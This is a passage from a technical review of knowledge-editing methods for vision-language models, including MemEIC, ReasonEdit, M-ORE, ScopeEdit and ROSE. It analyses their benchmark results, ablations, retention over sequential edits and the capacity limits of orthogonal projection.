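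This question is awkward for an outside memory because it comes with the same photograph as the stored image edit but doesn't contain Trump's name, which is what the stored text edit is about. A single search could easily find the image edit and miss the text edit. LiveEdit's routing matches a question with stored edits only once, so it can't use the name from one edit to look for another. Portability tests don't cover this case because they combine an edit with something the model already knew. Even that rarely worked when Nikandrou and colleagues tried it in CulturalBind.

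### A benchmark of paired edits

*MemEIC* (Seong, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for such questions, CCKEB (Continual and Compositional Knowledge Editing Benchmark). It pairs image edits from VLKEB with matching text edits, with 5,000 pairs for training and 1,278 for testing. In one pair, the image edit makes the model recognise a picture from *Ratatouille* as *Finding Nemo*, and the text edit changes the distributor of *Finding Nemo* from Walt Disney to Warner Bros. The combined question asks which company distributed the movie in the picture, and the correct answer is "Warner Bros."

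Compositional reliability is the score on these combined questions:

compositional reliability = average over pairs of 1[model(image, combined question) = answer required by the text edit].

The test runs 500 edits in sequence, with questions after gaps of 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100 edits. The two edits in a pair are always consecutive, so the benchmark doesn't test cases where a fact changes hundreds of unrelated edits after the photograph was corrected.

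The measure also checks only the final answer, which can be right for the wrong reason. Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid-DMKG*, tested chains of two to five facts that begin with a single image edit, and asked about each step as well as the final answer. On LLaVA, IKE got 38.93% of the final answers right but every step right in only 16.38% of cases, so at least 58% of its correct answers came with a mistake in the chain. Their method, which follows the chain one link at a time through a graph of stored facts, scored 53.75% and 29.90% on the same two measures. Some of this advantage comes from the graph, which supplies facts that must come from the model itself when other editors are used.

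### How MemEIC joins two edits

Seong and colleagues presented their editor, MemEIC, at NeurIPS 2025. It keeps one memory for image edits and another for text edits, and also writes every edit into the model's weights.

For the *Finding Nemo* question, GPT-4o first splits the text into a visual part, which asks what the movie in the picture is, and a textual part, which asks who distributed that movie. MemEIC searches the visual memory for the edit with the highest

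score = 0.5 × cos(image, stored image) + 0.5 × cos(question, stored question),

where cos is cosine similarity. This search returns "Finding Nemo". MemEIC inserts the name into the textual part, which now resembles the stored text edit closely enough for a search by wording to find "Warner Bros." It then places both stored edits in the prompt, ahead of the original question.

Inside the model, MemEIC adds two LoRA adapters (trainable low-rank updates) to the feed-forward blocks. Image edits train the visual adapter and text edits train the textual one. A question about only one kind of knowledge activates only the matching adapter. A combined question activates both, along with a connector that changes how attention forms its queries Q and keys K:

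Q = h(W_Q + ΔW_Q), K = h(W_K + ΔW_K).

Here h holds the hidden vectors, W_Q and W_K are the original matrices, and the two Δ terms are further low-rank updates. The connector is meant to let positions affected by one adapter use information from positions affected by the other. Seong and colleagues train it on 500 examples, some with wrong facts in the prompt to keep the model from learning to always follow the memory. They then freeze the connector, while the adapters keep changing with every edit.

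### What survives 100 later edits

The table gives LLaVA-1.5's scores at a gap of 0 and then at a gap of 100. The visual and textual reliability scores measure each half of a pair separately.

| Editor | Visual reliability | Textual reliability | Compositional reliability | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 99.57, 74.76 | 99.87, 68.81 | 78.42, 49.06 | 6.66, 4.53 |
| LoRA | 99.32, 67.14 | 99.92, 63.18 | 80.14, 53.37 | 9.56, 8.25 |
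| MEND | 8.37, 0.33 | 7.55, 0.98 | 5.04, 0.06 | 5.60, 0.08 |
| SERAC | 65.46, 60.13 | 87.44, 86.33 | 40.92, 40.38 | 1.40, 1.41 |
| WISE | 81.17, 82.04 | 97.69, 87.72 | 49.47, 48.16 | 28.41, 25.10 |
| MemEIC | 99.66, 98.48 | 99.94, 88.77 | 85.16, 77.36 | 47.79, 43.17 |

MemEIC leads LoRA on combined questions by only 5 points just after the edits, but by 24 points after 100 more edits. On MiniGPT-4, the lead grows from 4 to 19 points. So most of the advantage comes from retaining earlier edits, and much less from combining new ones.

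FT-L and LoRA may get their high initial scores by repeating the text edit's answer rather than by combining edits. The text edit is made last, and its answer is also the answer to the combined question, so a model that now says "Warner Bros." whenever it is asked about a film's distributor would pass without recognising the picture. FT-L's image locality of 6.66 shows that its edits affect unrelated inputs about that broadly. Asking the same question about a picture from another film would expose this, but the benchmark has no such test.

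SERAC's scores suggest that partial credit inflates this measure too. Its textual reliability at a gap of 0 is 87.44 on LLaVA-1.5 and 44.51 on MiniGPT-4, yet its compositional reliability is about 41 on both. If SERAC were combining edits, such a large difference in textual reliability should affect its compositional reliability. The unedited models might also score roughly 41, though Seong and colleagues don't report their scores. If 41 is the baseline, MemEIC keeps 82% of its initial improvement after 100 more edits, and LoRA keeps 32%.

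Image locality is MemEIC's clearest weakness. It changes more than half of the model's answers about unrelated images, even immediately after an edit.

### What each part contributes

In the ablations on combined questions, Seong and colleagues replaced the memory search with perfect retrieval, which always puts the right stored edits in the prompt. The table shows compositional reliability measured immediately after the edits.

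| Version | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter | 77.47 | 69 |
| Separate visual and textual adapters | 70.05 | 60 |
| Perfect retrieval, no adapters | 64.93 | 56 |
| Perfect retrieval and separate adapters | 78.16 | 62 |
| Perfect retrieval, separate adapters and connector | 99.21 | 99 |

Separating the adapters makes combined questions harder, so the connector partly repairs a problem that the design creates. Separation does protect unrelated text. Averaged over the five gaps, text locality after image edits was 80.93 with separate adapters and 63.16 with a shared one of the same total size. Separation did not stop the adapters from forgetting. Average visual reliability was almost identical, at 74.73 with separate adapters and 74.60 with a shared one, and with separate adapters it fell from 99.96 at a gap of 0 to 70.24 at a gap of 100.

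With the connector, LLaVA-1.5 still scores 97.01 at a gap of 100, compared with 63.39 without it. But the connector's training examples have the same form as the test, usually with the answer in the prompt, so it might have learned to copy that answer. A connector trained without the adapters would show how much of the gain copying explains, but the ablations don't include one.

When half of the facts retrieved into the prompt were wrong, LLaVA-1.5 scored 86.3, compared with 98.3 under perfect retrieval. A model that relied on the prompt alone should score about 70, even with partial credit of 41 on the questions given wrong facts. The adapters must therefore be supplying some of the answers. They contribute less as they forget, and on the validation questions the score with half-wrong retrieval fell from 89.25 at a gap of 0 to 78.36 at a gap of 100.

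The connector's design also matters. A version built as a small separate network started at 87.25 on the same questions and fell to 5.25 after ten more edits. Seong and colleagues think this network could not adjust to changes in the adapters. MEND probably fails for a similar reason.

The image is essential for searching the memory. Searching by wording alone gave a reliability of 48.02 and an image locality of 4.02 on VLKEB edits. Adding the image raised these to 96.51 and 57.10.

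On combined questions, the full system, which has to find the edits itself, scores 85.16 at the start and 77.36 after 100 more edits. With perfect retrieval, the scores are 99.21 and 97.01, so imperfect retrieval lowers the score by about 14 points at the start and 20 points after the additional edits. Both the visual and textual searches have to succeed, and a wrong name from the visual memory makes the textual search look for the wrong fact. If each search succeeded 90% of the time, both would succeed only 81% of the time.

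### Storing reasons with the answer

A correction usually has reasons behind it, and the same reasons may apply to other questions. In *ReasonEdit*, Qiu, Hou and colleagues (2026) ask the user to write those reasons down. In one example, a model fails to identify what the stick on a woman's shoulder is made of. The user gives the answer, "bamboo", and several reasons, including that the stick looks firm but flexible and that bamboo is a wood with those properties.

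ReasonEdit, which appeared in February 2026, leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores each edit as a set of separate entries. One entry links the whole image and question to a sentence giving the answer. Each of the others links a statement to a part of the image that supports it. The user can crop these parts, or the model can choose the ones that seem to show what the statement describes.

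The key for each entry joins two vectors:

key = [vision-layer vector of image and text; w × sentence vector of text].

Vectors from a vision layer alone tend to group entries by picture, so a question can retrieve statements about the right image but the wrong subject. Vectors from a language layer tend to retrieve the right subject but the wrong image. To choose the vision layer and the weight w, Qiu and colleagues treat the vectors as a network with stronger links between closer vectors, then measure how much more link strength falls within the intended groups than expected by chance.

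For each question, ReasonEdit finds the five nearest keys and adds their sentences to the prompt. It retrieves nothing if the nearest key is farther than a cut-off, the 1st percentile of the distances between stored keys.

The five entries can come from different edits, so ReasonEdit could in principle supply both facts needed to answer a CCKEB question. Its tests check whether the model can reuse facts from one explanation, and whether it can answer the original question about a new scene that contains the facts it had overlooked, but none requires combining edits. ReasonEdit also searches only once, so it would have to find the fact about Trump without already having his name.

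### More than 5,000 edits

The sequential test uses A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs with human-written explanations. Four models each made between 5,188 and 7,197 mistakes on it, and the editors corrected these one at a time. After every 200 edits, Qiu and colleagues tested a random 50 of the edits made so far.

As edits accumulated, ReasonEdit's reliability and its generality to reworded questions and similar images stayed level and higher than the other editors'. GRACE and IKE came next on these three measures, and GRACE had the best locality, meaning it best preserved unrelated answers. Fine-tuning, MEND and BalancEdit declined on all three measures, and BalancEdit's locality also fell. Qiu and colleagues plot these results as curves but give no table of values.

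A separate test, in which the editors received a set of edits in advance, shows roughly how high the scores are. These scores are percentages for Qwen3-VL-8B on A-OKVQA.

| Editor | Edited questions | Reworded questions | Similar images | Facts from the explanation | Overlooked facts in a new scene | Unrelated answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 12 | 11 | 58 | 33 | 100 |
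| Fine-tuning | 48 | 45 | 44 | 24 | 45 | 28 |
| MEND | 28 | 28 | 29 | 19 | 27 | 22 |
| BalancEdit | 56 | 54 | 37 | 42 | 47 | 45 |
| IKE | 99 | 86 | 97 | 58 | 75 | 56 |
| GRACE | 98 | 86 | 83 | 60 | 69 | 87 |
| ReasonEdit | 99 | 92 | 97 | 79 | 95 | 91 |

The model chooses among four answers, so guessing would score about 25%. MEND's scores are close to that in every column, which suggests that its edits broke the model. The format also makes success easier for editors that put the answer in the prompt, because the model only has to pick the option that matches it. Something in the set-up helps GRACE too. With GRACE, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 85% of reworded questions correctly here but only 2.4% in CulturalBind.

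ReasonEdit's main advantage is in the two columns that depend on explanations. Stored explanations help only if a new question is close to the right key. When Qiu and colleagues gave GRACE the same explanations for LLaVA-1.5 on FVQA, a smaller dataset, its score on facts from them stayed at 76%, while ReasonEdit reached 87%.

Samples of 50 make individual points on the sequential curves imprecise. If an editor's true reliability is p, the standard error of one check is

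√(p(1 − p)/50).

The standard error is 4.2 points when p is 90% and 7.1 points when p is 50%, so the 95% margins are about ±8 and ±14. The published curves average five consecutive checks, which narrows the margins to roughly ±4 and ±6 but spreads a sudden drop over as many as 1,000 edits. A long decline under fine-tuning would still be clear, but a gap of a few points between GRACE and IKE at one moment could be sampling noise.

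Random sampling also mixes edits of all ages. After 5,000 edits, a sample of 50 contains on average two from the first 200. So the curves can show that an editor is getting worse, but not whether it has lost its oldest edits or stopped learning new ones.

### Finding the right entry in a growing store

An editor with an outside memory needs a threshold for how similar a question must be to a stored edit before the edit applies. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, tested different thresholds in their editor, VICE. It stores each edit with a written summary of the image and some worked examples, and adds all of this to the prompt when a question's similarity to the edit reaches the threshold. On E-VQA with LLaVA-1.5, a threshold of 0.50 gave an image generality of 98.4 but an image locality of only 75.0. At 0.65,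 generality was 96.9 and locality was 97.2. At 0.85, image generality fell to 65.3.

VICE also has to reject the false matches that come with a larger store, so it uses a small trained network to separate related from unrelated questions. Without this network, image locality fell from 85% after one edit to 76% after 1,000. With it, image locality stayed at 98% or above, and reliability was 100% after both one edit and 1,000. So a memory of 1,000 edits can work well, but Wang and colleagues trained a separate network for each dataset, using examples of the kinds of unrelated question that appear in the test. They did not test VICE on questions that combine edits.

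ReasonEdit's cut-off could let through too many false matches as its store grows. If an unrelated question is about as far from the stored keys as those keys are from one another, each key has a 1% chance of falling within the cut-off. A store of 100 keys would then produce one false match on average, and 10,000 keys would produce 100. Real unrelated questions may lie further away, and an irrelevant sentence in the prompt doesn't always change the answer. Still, Qiu and colleagues report lower locality on A-OKVQA than on FVQA for all four models, and A-OKVQA supplied seven to nine times as many errors to correct.

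Stored explanations also have to be correct. Qiu and colleagues replaced half of the statements with random, irrelevant sentences. InstructBLIP's accuracy on the edited questions hardly changed, because the answer has its own entry, but its score on facts from the explanations fell from 87% to 77%. Random sentences are an easy test, since they seldom resemble a later question. The tests don't include plausible mistakes, such as a wrong rule for telling two plants apart, which would be retrieved for exactly the questions they could cause the model to get wrong.

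Storage is a minor problem at this scale. ReasonEdit needs about 26 KB per edit on Qwen3-VL-8B, or 130 MB for 5,000 edits, but it compares every new question with every key. To slow the memory's growth, it merges entries whose keys are nearly identical, which saves about a fifth of the space. The merged entry keeps the sentences from both, so correcting the same question about the same image twice leaves the model with both the old answer and the new one, as with LiveEdit.

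## Can the weights be rewritten without overwriting earlier edits?

An external memory grows with every correction, and the system has to search it for the right entry each time it gets a question. Writing corrections into the weights avoids that search, but each new correction must then leave the model's answers from all earlier edits unchanged. M-ORE, ScopeEdit and ROSE, all from 2026, are designed to do this by controlling the direction of each weight change.

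### Removing the overlap between two edits

The earlier example had two edits with the keys (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), whose images share one strong feature. A plain rank-one update for the second edit passes 90% of its correction on to the first. An editor can prevent this by removing from the second key the part that lies along the first. That part is 0.9 × (1, 0, 3) = (0.9, 0, 2.7), which leaves

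r = (0, 1, 3) − (0.9, 0, 2.7) = (−0.9, 1, 0.3).

The dot product of r and (1, 0, 3) is zero, so an update built from r cannot change the first edit's output. To give the second edit its full correction e, the update must be

ΔW = e rᵀ / (r·k₂) = e rᵀ / 1.9.

Only 1.9 of the second key's squared length of 10 remains, so the weight change has to be √(10/1.9), or about 2.3, times as large as the plain one. This update protects the first edit but can do more harm to other inputs. The table gives the share of the second correction that reaches those inputs. A negative share means the output moves in the opposite direction.

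| Input | Key | Plain update | Update along r |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first edit | (1, 0, 3) | 90% | 0% |
| The first edit's question with a new photograph | (1, 0, 2) | 60% | −16% |
| The second edit's question with no image | (0, 1, 0) | 10% | 53% |
| The first edit's question with no image | (1, 0, 0) | 0% | −47% |

Only the exact key that the editor stored is completely protected from the correction. A new photograph of the same subject still receives part of the correction, though less than before, and both text-only questions receive more of it than before.

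### How M-ORE makes used directions expensive

M-ORE (Li et al., May 2026) discourages overlap between edits but does not forbid it. Li and colleagues designed it to stop large visual features from dominating the editor's statistics and to stop successive edits from reusing the same weights.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a matrix by −ηg, where g is the gradient and η sets the size of the step. M-ORE looks for a change that stays close to this step but has little effect on earlier inputs. It minimises

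‖ΔW + ηg‖² + Tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ), with C = Σ k kᵀ.

The sum in C covers the keys from earlier steps. The second term equals Σ |ΔW k|², the total squared change in the layer's output for those keys. Setting the derivative to zero gives ΔW + ηg + ΔW C = 0, so

ΔW = −ηg (I + C)⁻¹.

The inverse shrinks the step most along the directions that earlier keys used most.

C is too large to maintain for every layer. The second feed-forward matrix in LLaVA-1.5's 7-billion-parameter version takes keys with 11,008 entries, so C would hold about 121 million numbers. M-ORE therefore writes each layer's change as ΔW = BA. The rows of A are 512 perpendicular directions of unit length, which M-ORE picks at random and then freezes. Only B changes, starting from zero. Multiplying a key by A gives its 512 coordinates, z = Ak, and M-ORE averages these over the relevant tokens to get one vector z̄ for each edit. The record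 of past edits and the new step are then

S = λI + Σ z̄ z̄ᵀ and ΔB = −ηG (I + S)⁻¹,

where G is the gradient for B and λ is a constant that restrains every direction equally.

Freezing A matters because the stored correction is the product BA. If A changed, every earlier correction would change even if B stayed the same, and the record S would describe coordinates that no longer exist.

M-ORE edits the last seven language layers and the projector, and keeps a separate record for each, so the projector's large features cannot distort the language layers' records. Image tokens also pass through the language layers, so M-ORE uses masks to separate them from text tokens when it calculates the averages.

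After each edit, M-ORE has to add z̄ to the record and find the new inverse. The Sherman–Morrison formula does this without inverting the matrix again. With P = (I + S)⁻¹,

P_new = P − (P z̄ z̄ᵀ P) / (1 + z̄ᵀ P z̄).

Each edit uses the P from the previous edit, then updates P for the next one. The thousandth edit takes the same amount of computation as the first.

### How much does the penalty protect?

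Suppose every edit has a z̄ of length 1 in the same direction. P starts at 1/(1 + λ) in that direction, and each use of the formula turns a value p into p/(1 + p). After n edits the value is

1 / (1 + λ + n).

A smaller step disturbs old edits less, but the model also learns less from the new one. Li and colleagues set λ to 2,000 for LLaVA-1.5, so the hundred-and-first step is only 5% smaller than the first (1/2,101 compared with 1/2,001). If λ were zero, it would be 1/101 the size of the first.

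In the three-number example, 90% of the second correction reaches the first key if that key isn't recorded. Recording it reduces this interference to 31% when λ is zero, but only to 89.9% when λ is 2,000. At the higher λ, the share is still 82% even after 100 earlier edits with the first key.

The penalty would be stronger if real vectors were longer. For 100 edits in one direction to halve the step, each z̄ would need a squared length of about 20. The paper doesn't report these lengths, and neither of its two main ablations removes the record of past edits. It tests different values of λ and finds that small ones harm locality. But lowering λ from 2,000 to 100 also makes the first step about 20 times larger, so the harm could come from the larger step and not from a weaker memory. Running M-ORE with P fixed at its starting value would show whether the record of past edits matters.

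Some indirect evidence suggests that the record matters. When M-ORE added up each edit's individual key vectors instead of using their average, its mean score after 100 caption edits rose from 90.73 to 92.43. Changing the random directions in A moved that score by less than half a point, so the random choice of directions is unlikely to explain the gain.

### M-ORE after 100 edits

The table gives M-ORE's results after 100 edits. Reliability was 100 after one edit in all four tests.

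| Backbone and dataset | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, E-VQA | 96.05 | 92.05 | 94.06 | 91.77 | 88.85 |
| BLIP-2, E-IC | 83.14 | 78.17 | 60.08 | 95.51 | 95.58 |
| LLaVA-1.5, E-VQA | 97.43 | 94.30 | 85.40 | 96.32 | 91.90 |
| LLaVA-1.5, E-IC | 94.64 | 93.27 | 78.66 | 97.39 | 89.71 |

M-ORE is weakest on captions with new images, especially on BLIP-2, where its image generality was 93.75 after one edit. With LLaVA-1.5's settings and no further tuning, it also reached a caption reliability of 93.66 on Qwen2-VL and 91.85 on Qwen3-VL. It is unclear whether these scores, like the others in the paper, measure retention.

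The main ablation let A change along with B. After 100 caption edits on LLaVA-1.5, this lowered reliability from 94.64 to 83.70, text locality from 97.39 to 80.86 and image locality from 89.71 to 44.43. The average of the five measures fell from 90.73 to 72.63. Overwriting doesn't explain all of this harm, because training A had already lowered image locality from 100.00 to 81.36 after a single edit, when there were no earlier edits to overwrite. Training A also gives each edit more weights to disturb. But the gap in the average between the two versions nearly triples between 1 and 100 edits, as it should if the coordinates drift.

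Li and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing the frozen directions. After 100 edits, reliability was 90.07 with directions taken from training data, 71.43 with Gaussian random numbers and 8.94 with Xavier initialisation, another random scheme. They attribute M-ORE's better result to its perpendicular directions. But random directions in a space with 11,008 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.01. The lengths of the rows may matter more than their angles, because doubling every row roughly quadruples the weight change.

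### ScopeEdit and the reach of an edit

Protecting an edit from later ones doesn't guarantee that it applies to the right questions. Before designing ScopeEdit (July 2026), Li and colleagues examined M-ORE edits on LLaVA-1.5 that had succeeded on the edited question. Only 62.2% of these edits also carried over to variants (scoring at least 80% on both kinds of generality) without changing unrelated answers. Li and colleagues scored each edit just after making it, so later edits did not cause the failures.

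ScopeEdit splits the frozen directions in each language layer into two perpendicular sets, or branches:

- **The local branch** always takes part in an edit. Its record of past edits contains keys from the question alone.
- **The shared branch** is meant to carry the edit over to new images and wordings. Its record contains keys from the image and question together, and a gate controls how much it writes.

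The gate compares the image's vector with the question's vector in the shared directions:

γ = σ(β(cos − τ)) × (shorter length / longer length).

Here cos is their cosine similarity, τ is a threshold, β sets how sharply the gate opens, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. In a made-up example with τ = 0.5 and β = 10, if the cosine is 0.8 and one vector is twice as long as the other, γ is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.48. If the cosine is 0.2 with the same lengths, γ falls to 0.02 and the shared branch writes almost nothing.

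ScopeEdit's gate acts only during the edit, when it limits how much the shared branch learns. Afterwards both branches are part of the weights and affect every input, so the gate doesn't restrict which questions the edit applies to. The local branch is also less local than its name suggests, because its gradient is computed from the same image, question and answer as the shared branch's.

The published algorithm starts P at the identity matrix, which corresponds to λ = 0 in M-ORE. Its penalty would then be far stronger, halving the step after one unit-length edit. But the local branch uses the same η (0.1) as M-ORE on LLaVA-1.5, so its first step would be about 2,000 times larger than M-ORE's. At least one of the two descriptions probably omits some scaling.

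Ablations on LLaVA-1.5 captions support using two branches. After 100 edits, image generality was 86.49 with both branches and 78.39 with one. Leaving the gate fully open raised image generality to 89.84 but lowered text locality from 98.16 to 94.98 and image locality from 91.62 to 89.83.

The comparison with M-ORE depends on which M-ORE results one uses. Li and colleagues reran M-ORE for the ScopeEdit paper, and several scores differ considerably from those in their first paper. The table gives image generality after 100 edits.

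| Backbone and dataset | M-ORE, first paper | M-ORE, ScopeEdit paper | ScopeEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, E-VQA | 94.06 | 83.91 | 88.84 |
| BLIP-2, E-IC | 60.08 | 66.31 | 85.48 |
| LLaVA-1.5, E-VQA | 85.40 | 80.76 | 84.18 |
| LLaVA-1.5, E-IC | 78.66 | 78.29 | 86.35 |
| Qwen2-VL, E-IC | 80.15 | 72.98 | 77.96 |
| Qwen3-VL, E-IC | 80.50 | 65.38 | 73.75 |

ScopeEdit beats the new M-ORE runs in all six tests but beats the original runs in only two, both on captions. The caption gains with BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 are large enough to be credible. On the Qwen models, ScopeEdit's reported improvement is smaller than the difference between the two M-ORE runs. The paper also doesn't repeat the 62.2% count with ScopeEdit, which would have been the most direct test of whether the method achieves its purpose.

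Editing the vision encoder as well seems to help with new images. When ScopeEdit also changed the encoder's last three layers, its image generality on LLaVA-1.5 rose 3.4 points to 87.55 on E-VQA and 4.6 points to 90.95 on E-IC. M-ORE also improved on E-VQA, from 85.40 to 92.82, but its reliability fell by 5 points.

### Do these edits survive later ones?

One test in the ScopeEdit paper, on VLKEB, does measure retention. The paper labels the results as after 1 and 100 edits, but its fine-tuning and SERAC scores match those Huang and colleagues reported after 0 and 100 later edits. Each cell below gives the scores at those two points.

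| Backbone and editor | Reliability | Image generality | Image locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, M-ORE | 98.70, 73.03 | 91.26, 70.33 | 12.23, 9.15 | 36.01, 35.24 |
| BLIP-2, ScopeEdit | 98.35, 80.64 | 93.02, 73.09 | 13.48, 10.52 | 34.38, 36.65 |
| LLaVA-1.5, M-ORE | 94.57, 93.31 | 91.31, 90.47 | 57.33, 51.53 | 60.79, 60.62 |
| LLaVA-1.5, ScopeEdit | 100.00, 94.47 | 99.10, 91.40 | 53.05, 51.24 | 60.42, 60.69 |

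On LLaVA-1.5, M-ORE loses about 1 point of reliability over 100 later edits, while FT-L loses 28. On BLIP-2, M-ORE loses 26 points, ScopeEdit 18, and FT-L 53. M-ORE and ScopeEdit may forget on BLIP-2 partly because its set of directions is smaller, 128 instead of 512.

Image locality is far worse on VLKEB than on E-VQA, where ScopeEdit scored 96.80 on BLIP-2 and 91.39 on LLaVA-1.5 after 100 edits. VLKEB's unrelated images resemble the edited ones, and most of the damage is present before any later edits. The penalty on used directions cannot prevent this damage because it protects only inputs like those already in the record.

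The portability scores are a weak measure of retention. ScopeEdit's portability on BLIP-2 rises slightly while its reliability falls by 18 points, so the model probably answers many of the portability questions the same way whether or not it retains the edit.

### ROSE: a copied layer and a hard constraint

ROSE, which Song and colleagues presented in November 2026, applies the exact subtraction from the start of this section. It copies the second feed-forward matrix in layer 26 and writes all the edits into the copy. For each edit, it takes up to 25 gradient steps and then stores an image direction, which is the average key over all image tokens, and a question direction, which is the key at the last token of the question.

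Before storing a direction, ROSE removes the parts that lie along directions already in that set and rescales the rest to length 1. It then combines the image and question sets into a matrix Q with perpendicular columns. During later edits, each gradient g becomes

(g − g Q Qᵀ) ⊙ M,

where ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one. The subtraction removes everything along the stored directions. M is a mask of ones and zeros that determines which weights may change.

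An advantage of editing only one layer is that everything before the copied matrix stays frozen, so an old question produces the same key after 1,000 edits as it did at first. M-ORE edits the projector and seven successive layers, so a change in a lower layer can change the keys in the layers above and make those layers' records out of date.

The protection still has gaps. If an image had two tokens with the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), ROSE would store only the direction of their average, (0.5, 0.5). A later change along (1, −1) would not affect the output for the average key, but it would shift the two tokens' outputs in opposite directions. The stored question key also covers only the position that produces the first answer token. An answer such as "Fort Smith" needs at least one more token, and the key at the position that produces it has no protection of its own.

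### How does the mask start?

The mask lets a weight change only if it already differs from its original value by more than a threshold. ROSE sets the threshold so that the half of the weights that have changed most can keep changing. Before the first edit, every difference is zero and none exceeds the threshold, so the formula as written would block every weight. The published algorithm avoids this by making the first edit with the raw gradient, without a mask or a projection.

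Because of that exception, the first edit in the sequence, whatever its subject, may largely determine which half of the weights all later edits can use. From the second edit on, a blocked weight receives no gradient, so it can hardly catch up with the weights that the mask allows to change. It can become editable again mainly when some of those weights drift back towards their original values.

The mask can also undo the projection. In the three-number example, the first edit changes the third weight most, because its key is (1, 0, 3). If the mask allowed only that weight to change, the safe direction (−0.9, 1, 0.3) would become (0, 0, 0.3). Both keys have a 3 in that position, so the second correction would apply in full to the first edit too. With thousands of weights, such errors should partly cancel. ROSE's optimiser, AdamW, also moves the update away from the safe direction, because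 it rescales each weight's step separately.

### What each part of ROSE protects

For each question, a gate controls whether the copied layer can contribute to the answer. It compares the image and the question separately with the stored features of every edit and keeps the highest similarity for each. Both similarities must exceed 0.4. In addition, at least one must exceed 0.96 or the two must be within 0.01 of each other. If the gate opens, ROSE uses the copied layer's output only where it differs unusually strongly from the original layer's.

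The table gives ablation results after 1,000 VLKEB edits to LLaVA-1.5.

| Version | Reliability | Image generality | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ROSE | 95.24 | 84.53 | 100.00 | 88.39 |
| No orthogonal projection | 78.71 | 71.05 | 100.00 | 85.50 |
| No mask on the weights | 90.07 | 78.09 | 100.00 | 88.14 |
| No gate | 91.98 | 89.02 | 76.87 | 25.97 |
| Copied layer's whole output used | 96.28 | 83.30 | 100.00 | 84.37 |
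| Image and question not separated | 91.05 | 85.63 | 100.00 | 40.54 |

The projection protects earlier edits, and without it reliability falls to 78.71, close to the 79.16 from plain fine-tuning. The gate protects unrelated images, which the projection barely affects. Separating image and question features adds 48 points of image locality, most likely because the gate also relies on those features.

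Removing the mask lowers reliability by 5 points but changes image locality by only 0.25 points, although Song and colleagues say the mask safeguards the model's original abilities. They argue that projection without a mask constrains the edits too much, but removing the mask allows more weights to change. A simpler possibility is that the mask reduces interference by limiting how many weights change.

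Small differences in this table may not be meaningful. Removing the gate lowers reliability by 3 points, but it shouldn't, because an edited image and question should match their own stored features almost perfectly and open the gate. If that drop reflects variation between runs, the mask's 5-point effect is uncertain, while the projection's 17-point effect is much more likely to be real. Results with other masks are also odd. Reliability was 96.55 when 90% of the weights could change, but 90.07 when all of them could.

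### ROSE over 1,000 edits

Each cell gives ROSE's scores on LLaVA-1.5 after 1, 100 and 1,000 edits.

| Dataset | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLKEB | 100.00, 98.22, 95.24 | 98.85, 95.00, 92.74 | 88.87, 93.80, 84.53 | 98.72, 95.31, 88.39 |
| E-VQA | 100.00, 97.00, 97.59 | 93.92, 85.22, 80.85 | 92.92, 83.97, 77.81 | 100.00, 99.38, 95.52 |
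| E-IC | 100.00, 93.28, 90.65 | 94.23, 87.55, 82.52 | 94.90, 82.30, 72.22 | 99.55, 100.00, 97.42 |

Reliability after 1,000 edits to MiniGPT-4 was slightly lower, at 91.12 on VLKEB, 92.35 on E-VQA and 86.90 on E-IC.

On E-VQA, reliability falls by only 2 points over the sequence, but text generality falls by 13 and image generality by 15. The damage is probably in the copied weights. ROSE protects the exact keys it stored, but a reworded question or new photograph has a slightly different key, like (1, 0, 2) in the first table, and later edits can still change the output for that key. The gate is an unlikely cause. As ROSE stores more edits, a reworded question's best match can only improve, so the gate should usually open more easily.

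The gate could explain the decline in image locality on VLKEB. It finds the best image match and the best question match separately, so the two can come from different edits. Many VLKEB questions are worded almost identically, so an unrelated question with similar wording could pass the 0.96 text threshold. Its image would then need a similarity of only 0.4 to any stored image, which becomes more likely as the store grows.

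### Training on variants of an edit

One response to weak generality is to train on variants of each edit. *Beyond Binary Edits* (May 2026) introduced ASAM, an add-on for existing editors. ASAM makes small changes to the internal vectors for the image and question, in directions that make the required answer less likely. It then trains the edited layer to produce nearly the same output for all the variants. It does this by stacking the outputs in a matrix and penalising every singular value except the largest, because a matrix of identical outputs has only one nonzero singular value.

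On BLIP-2 and E-VQA, adding ASAM to WISE raised generality after 100 edits from 34.90 to 50.90. Reliability rose only from 48.63 to 51.20, so ASAM helped edits apply more widely without doing much to preserve them. Text locality improved from 88.76 to 99.23, but image locality fell from an already very low 7.33 to 3.38, so the paper's claim that locality is maintained is true only for text.

### When does the layer run out of room?

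Every direction that ROSE protects is one that later edits cannot use. Keys in the copied layer have 11,008 entries, so there are at most 11,008 perpendicular directions. ROSE adds up to two per edit and would therefore fill the layer after

11,008 / 2 = 5,504 edits.

Once the protected directions fill the space, subtracting them from the gradient would leave zero. Song and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their longest test made 1,000 edits, which could fill at most 18% of the space.

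The protected space probably keeps growing by close to two directions per edit, because ROSE skips a direction only if the part outside the space has a length of 0.00001 or less. For example, a key of length 1 whose outside part has length 0.01 has 99.99% of its squared length inside the space, but it still adds a new direction.

Editing would become difficult before the layer was full. For a random key, the share of squared length left after n edits averages 1 − 2n/11,008, which is 82% after 1,000 edits and 9% after 5,000. At 5,000 edits, the weight change would have to be about 3.3 times as large as an unrestricted one. Real keys resemble one another, so less of each new key would remain. In the three-number example, protecting a single direction removed 81% of the second key's squared length, compared with an average of one third for a random key.

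Song and colleagues suggest making room by keeping only the directions that account for most of the stored features, but they have not tested this. This approach would first drop the directions that few edits use. When edits have similar questions and images, those may be the directions that distinguish them.

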